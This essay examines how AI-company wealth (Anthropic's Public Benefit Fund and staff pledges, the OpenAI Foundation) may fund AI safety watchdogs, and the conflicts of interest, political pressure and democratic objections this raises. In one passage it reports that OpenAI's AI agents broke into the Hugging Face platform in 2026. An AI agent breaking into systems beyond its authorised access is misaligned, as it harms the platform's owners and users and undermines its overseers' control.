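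Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October and put 5 per cent of its shares into it. Its board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises 50 per cent above a baseline. That baseline is reportedly the $83 sale price, so the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions possible uses including large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose out to AI. The fund is a limited liability company, and Anthropic has promised more detail about how the fund will be run.

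About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its donation programme, which matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock and would draw about $53 billion in matches, at a share price of $95. The average match would be 2.3 to 1, so most of the pledged shares seem to belong to longer-serving employees.

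The co-founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares is the largest of Anthropic's three channels and the least certain. In its filing, the company describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The filing is good evidence of how little the founders are legally bound to do, since a company that misleads investors in such a document can be sued, but it doesn't show how much they will give.

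Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that the company's seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. Each founder keeps a say in how those votes are cast as long as they hold at least 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they had when the company listed. A founder could therefore give away 98 per cent of those shares and still help to run the company whose products the donations might pay someone to inspect. A separate trust, however, appoints most of the board.

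### The OpenAI Foundation's first grants

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 per cent of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) lists the foundation's holding at the end of 2025 as $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held.

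The OpenAI Foundation gave an early round of $40.5 million to nonprofits that work on civic engagement and job training. The head of another Californian foundation called this "an embarrassingly small amount", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The OpenAI Foundation increased its grants quickly in 2026. In September it announced more than $125 million to create and preserve scientific data, which Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, hope will help researchers find treatments for many diseases. In October it gave $50 million to 163 local nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each.

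None of these grants pays for scrutiny of OpenAI. The foundation's AI Resilience programme, which funds technical ways to reduce AI's risks, presents a clear conflict of interest because the foundation would be choosing who gets money to find OpenAI's mistakes while drawing its wealth from OpenAI and appointing the company's directors.

### Forty billion dollars a year

Alexander Berger has suggested that this wave of wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI would have to list their shares, and the new donors would have to spend about 10 per cent of their charitable assets each year. Berger was working from an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, and at a public debate in July he put the assets at perhaps $400 billion. The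 resulting $40 billion would be four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University who debated with Berger that evening, pointed out that wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, $400 billion would yield $4 billion to $6 billion. If the donors all used private foundations and paid out the legal minimum of 5 per cent, it would yield $20 billion. Reich also said that $40 billion might be too low, because donors who expect AI to bring an age of abundance within ten years have little reason to save when there may be less need for charity afterwards. In the debate, published by Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger himself warned that the range of outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests.

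The share price matters just as much. Anthropic's three channels hold about 3 billion shares, so each $1 fall in the price reduces the value of their holdings by about $3 billion. In the two trading days after the first day's close, the price fell by $9.53. Charity lost more than $28 billion on paper, about 15 times what all the funders in Manifund's forecast were expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

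Most of the new money will go to health, poverty or causes nobody has predicted, but AI safety is small enough that even a small share would transform it. Five per cent of Berger's figure of $40 billion a year would be $2 billion, more than the whole 2026 forecast, and would make AI companies and their staff the field's main source of income.

### Who pays the watchdogs

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example is Redwood Research, one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Berger says that such organisations clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

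So far, the example shows less dependence than Stan's phrase implies. Most of the money Coefficient Giving has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. A fall in OpenAI's value would not have bankrupted Redwood, and nothing in the public record suggests that Redwood softened its findings. Access is the more immediate weakness, because an outside body can study what happened inside a company only if the company lets it in, and OpenAI picked its own investigators.

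The worry about share prices is mainly about future funding. If donors hold all their wealth in one AI company's shares and give away a fixed fraction of it each year, a watchdog that receives $10 million a year from them has a financial stake in the company's share price. If the watchdog finds a serious flaw in the company's newest model and the share price falls by 30 per cent, the watchdog's income falls to $7 million, even though nobody has tried to punish it. Its staff can foresee this. An accident that frightened investors would also shrink the budget for scrutiny just when the public wanted more of it.

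Donations from Anthropic's employees could also create a conflict of interest when grantees investigate a rival. OpenAI would find it easier to dismiss a report by Redwood if a competitor's shareholders funded the group. An investigation of Anthropic would be even more awkward. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has no personal stake in the hostility between the two companies' leaders. He expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of organisations like his. That reduces the problem for Coefficient Giving, but a watchdog that raises money directly from Anthropic's staff would still have it.

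People, as well as money, move between these organisations. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving for the OpenAI Foundation, where he helps choose its health grants, and Karnofsky went from judging AI companies as a funder to working for one. Such moves are normal in a small field where few people have relevant experience. But a researcher or grantmaker who may later want a job at an AI company has a reason to avoid offending it, whoever employs them now.

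### Safeguards, and the donors who want to be watched

The simplest protection is for donors to sell their AI shares and diversify, so that their grantees' income no longer depends on one company's share price. Anthropic's employees could do this when the restrictions on their shares end. Selling would be harder for the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation, partly because Anthropic designed its fund to grow with the company and partly because sales on that scale could push the share price down.

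Grantees can also seek money from several funders. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was often reluctant to provide too much of an organisation's budget, because the grantee may end up accountable to the funder alone. The funder then has to choose between giving feedback that nobody else balances and leaving the grantee with no accountability. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's income but admitted that it was less comfortable with its share of its other AI grantees' income. Nearly ten years later, one funder still provides more than half of the field's money, so few groups can diversify their income.

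Reich suggests that new donors give through intermediaries such as Coefficient Giving so that they can spend quickly and well without hiring a large staff. This would also separate donors from grantees, so an AI company employee who was angry at a critic could not cut off a grant that someone else had chosen. However, it would give even more power to an already dominant intermediary.

Other protections are rules about particular kinds of money. METR has declined payment from the companies whose AI models it evaluates. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says community grantees may use any AI product or none. These rules are useful because outsiders can notice when someone breaks them, whereas a promise to respect a grantee's independence is much harder to check.

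Public money would not depend on AI shares. Berger thinks philanthropy has to come first because governments move slowly and their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. He hopes regulators will later hire people who learned the work at donor-funded organisations.

Defenders can reply that many of the new donors want strict scrutiny. Someone who works at an AI company because they believe AI could kill everyone, they can argue, gains nothing from a watchdog that misses a dangerous model. There is some evidence for this. Tallinn supported a cap on computing power despite his stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

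This reply is fair but incomplete. Strict rules can also benefit a leading company if smaller rivals find them harder to meet, and a donor can sincerely want scrutiny in general while finding each critical report unfair. A good test would be whether a group funded by Anthropic's staff keeps its funding after publishing a damaging report on the company. That hasn't been tested yet, because hardly any of the money has been given out.

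### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places fellows with technical knowledge in Washington. Some fellows worked for lawmakers involved in writing AI legislation. Critics told Politico that the programme drew attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from harms such as biased software. They also feared it would encourage licensing rules that favoured established companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellowships served the companies or promoted a fixed list of policies.

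The reporting showed who funded the fellows and where they worked, which constituents could not easily have found out themselves. It did not show that any fellow had changed a bill, which would be hard to establish because an office that asks for an AI specialist probably cares about AI already. Outside groups have paid for scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, and offices with small budgets value the help. This case differed in how much of the AI expertise was funded by a single donor with strong views on the subject.

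Direct political spending raises the same concern more openly. Anthropic says the shares in its Public Benefit Fund will not be used for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. The promise does not cover the personal money of its founders and staff, or the company's other money, which it can therefore use to support Public First Action.

### Attacks from the White House

By 2026 the funders had more powerful critics. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Donald Trump's White House had sharply criticised effective altruism and emphasised its least conventional interests, such as animal welfare and comparisons between the value of different lives. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 remark by Dario Amodei, then an individual donor explaining his choice of charity, that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or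 3 times worse than an infant's death". Budowich called it one of the "insane beliefs" of Anthropic's people.

Health planners make comparisons like the one in this remark whenever they choose between a programme that mostly saves babies and one that mostly saves adults, though the remark sounds callous out of context. Budowich showed that Amodei once held an unpopular view, but not that a donor had bought a policy or that a grant had gone to a friend, which are the more serious concerns about these funders.

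Berger had addressed the movement's reputation a few weeks earlier. He accepted that the label "effective altruism" carries "a lot of baggage", said that many of his staff come from outside the movement, and defended the aim of using evidence to help others as much as possible. He also admitted that being weird is a disadvantage, but argued that philanthropy should support some causes that have a strong moral case and no hope of winning a majority.

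Political pressure can distort giving. *Gilded Giving 2026*, a critical report on American philanthropy (Collins, DeVaan et al., 2026), complains that the biggest donors now defer to the president's politics. A foundation that fears an official investigation may avoid controversial grants, which would almost certainly include funding for efforts to persuade the government to restrain AI companies.

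### Rob Reich's objection, and his defence

In *Just Giving* (2018), Reich asks why a democracy should welcome large foundations at all. He defines big philanthropy as the use of private assets for public influence, which makes it a form of power that a democracy should scrutinize before giving thanks for it. In the debate with Berger, he imagined Bill Gates watching a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising, liking it, and deciding to launch a pilot in the United States, whereas nobody has to listen to the ideas about schools that Reich has while exercising.

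Collins and colleagues estimate that the public pays up to 73 cents of each dollar a very wealthy American donates, through taxes the donor avoids. The donor alone still chooses the cause. The tax objection applies less to Anthropic's fund, whose legal form brings no charitable deduction, but the objection to donors' power applies more because the fund can keep its grants secret.

Berger replies that a billionaire's giving is much like anyone else's, an attempt to act on a personal idea of what is good, and he thinks Reich leaves too little room for that freedom. He also points to people who go unrepresented in elections. Children who need a malaria vaccine cannot vote in the United States, and they have too little money to interest drug companies. The same is true of people not yet born.

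Reich does not want to abolish large foundations. He thinks they can pay for long experiments, which governments and companies do badly. A politician needs results before the next election and a company needs them before its investors lose patience, but a foundation can wait 20 years. He says philanthropy should then "audition for legitimacy" by presenting what worked to the public and letting elected governments decide whether to adopt it.

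This defence only partly fits research on catastrophic risks. Foundations can fund work over the long periods such research needs, but they have more difficulty showing the public that it merits adoption. They cannot show voters a disaster that did not happen, and Reich himself regards bets on events centuries away as largely guesswork. Foundations can still present smaller results to the public. Donors paid for early work on testing AI models, and Britain and the United States later set up government institutes to do some of this work, which is close to what Reich has in mind.

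He also warned that the danger of plutocracy grows as donors move from testing ideas to changing policy. On that view, funding research on AI risk is easier to defend than funding congressional fellows. Lawmakers are supposed to judge whether donors' experiments deserve public support, but through the fellowships, one of those donors was paying some of the lawmakers' advisers.
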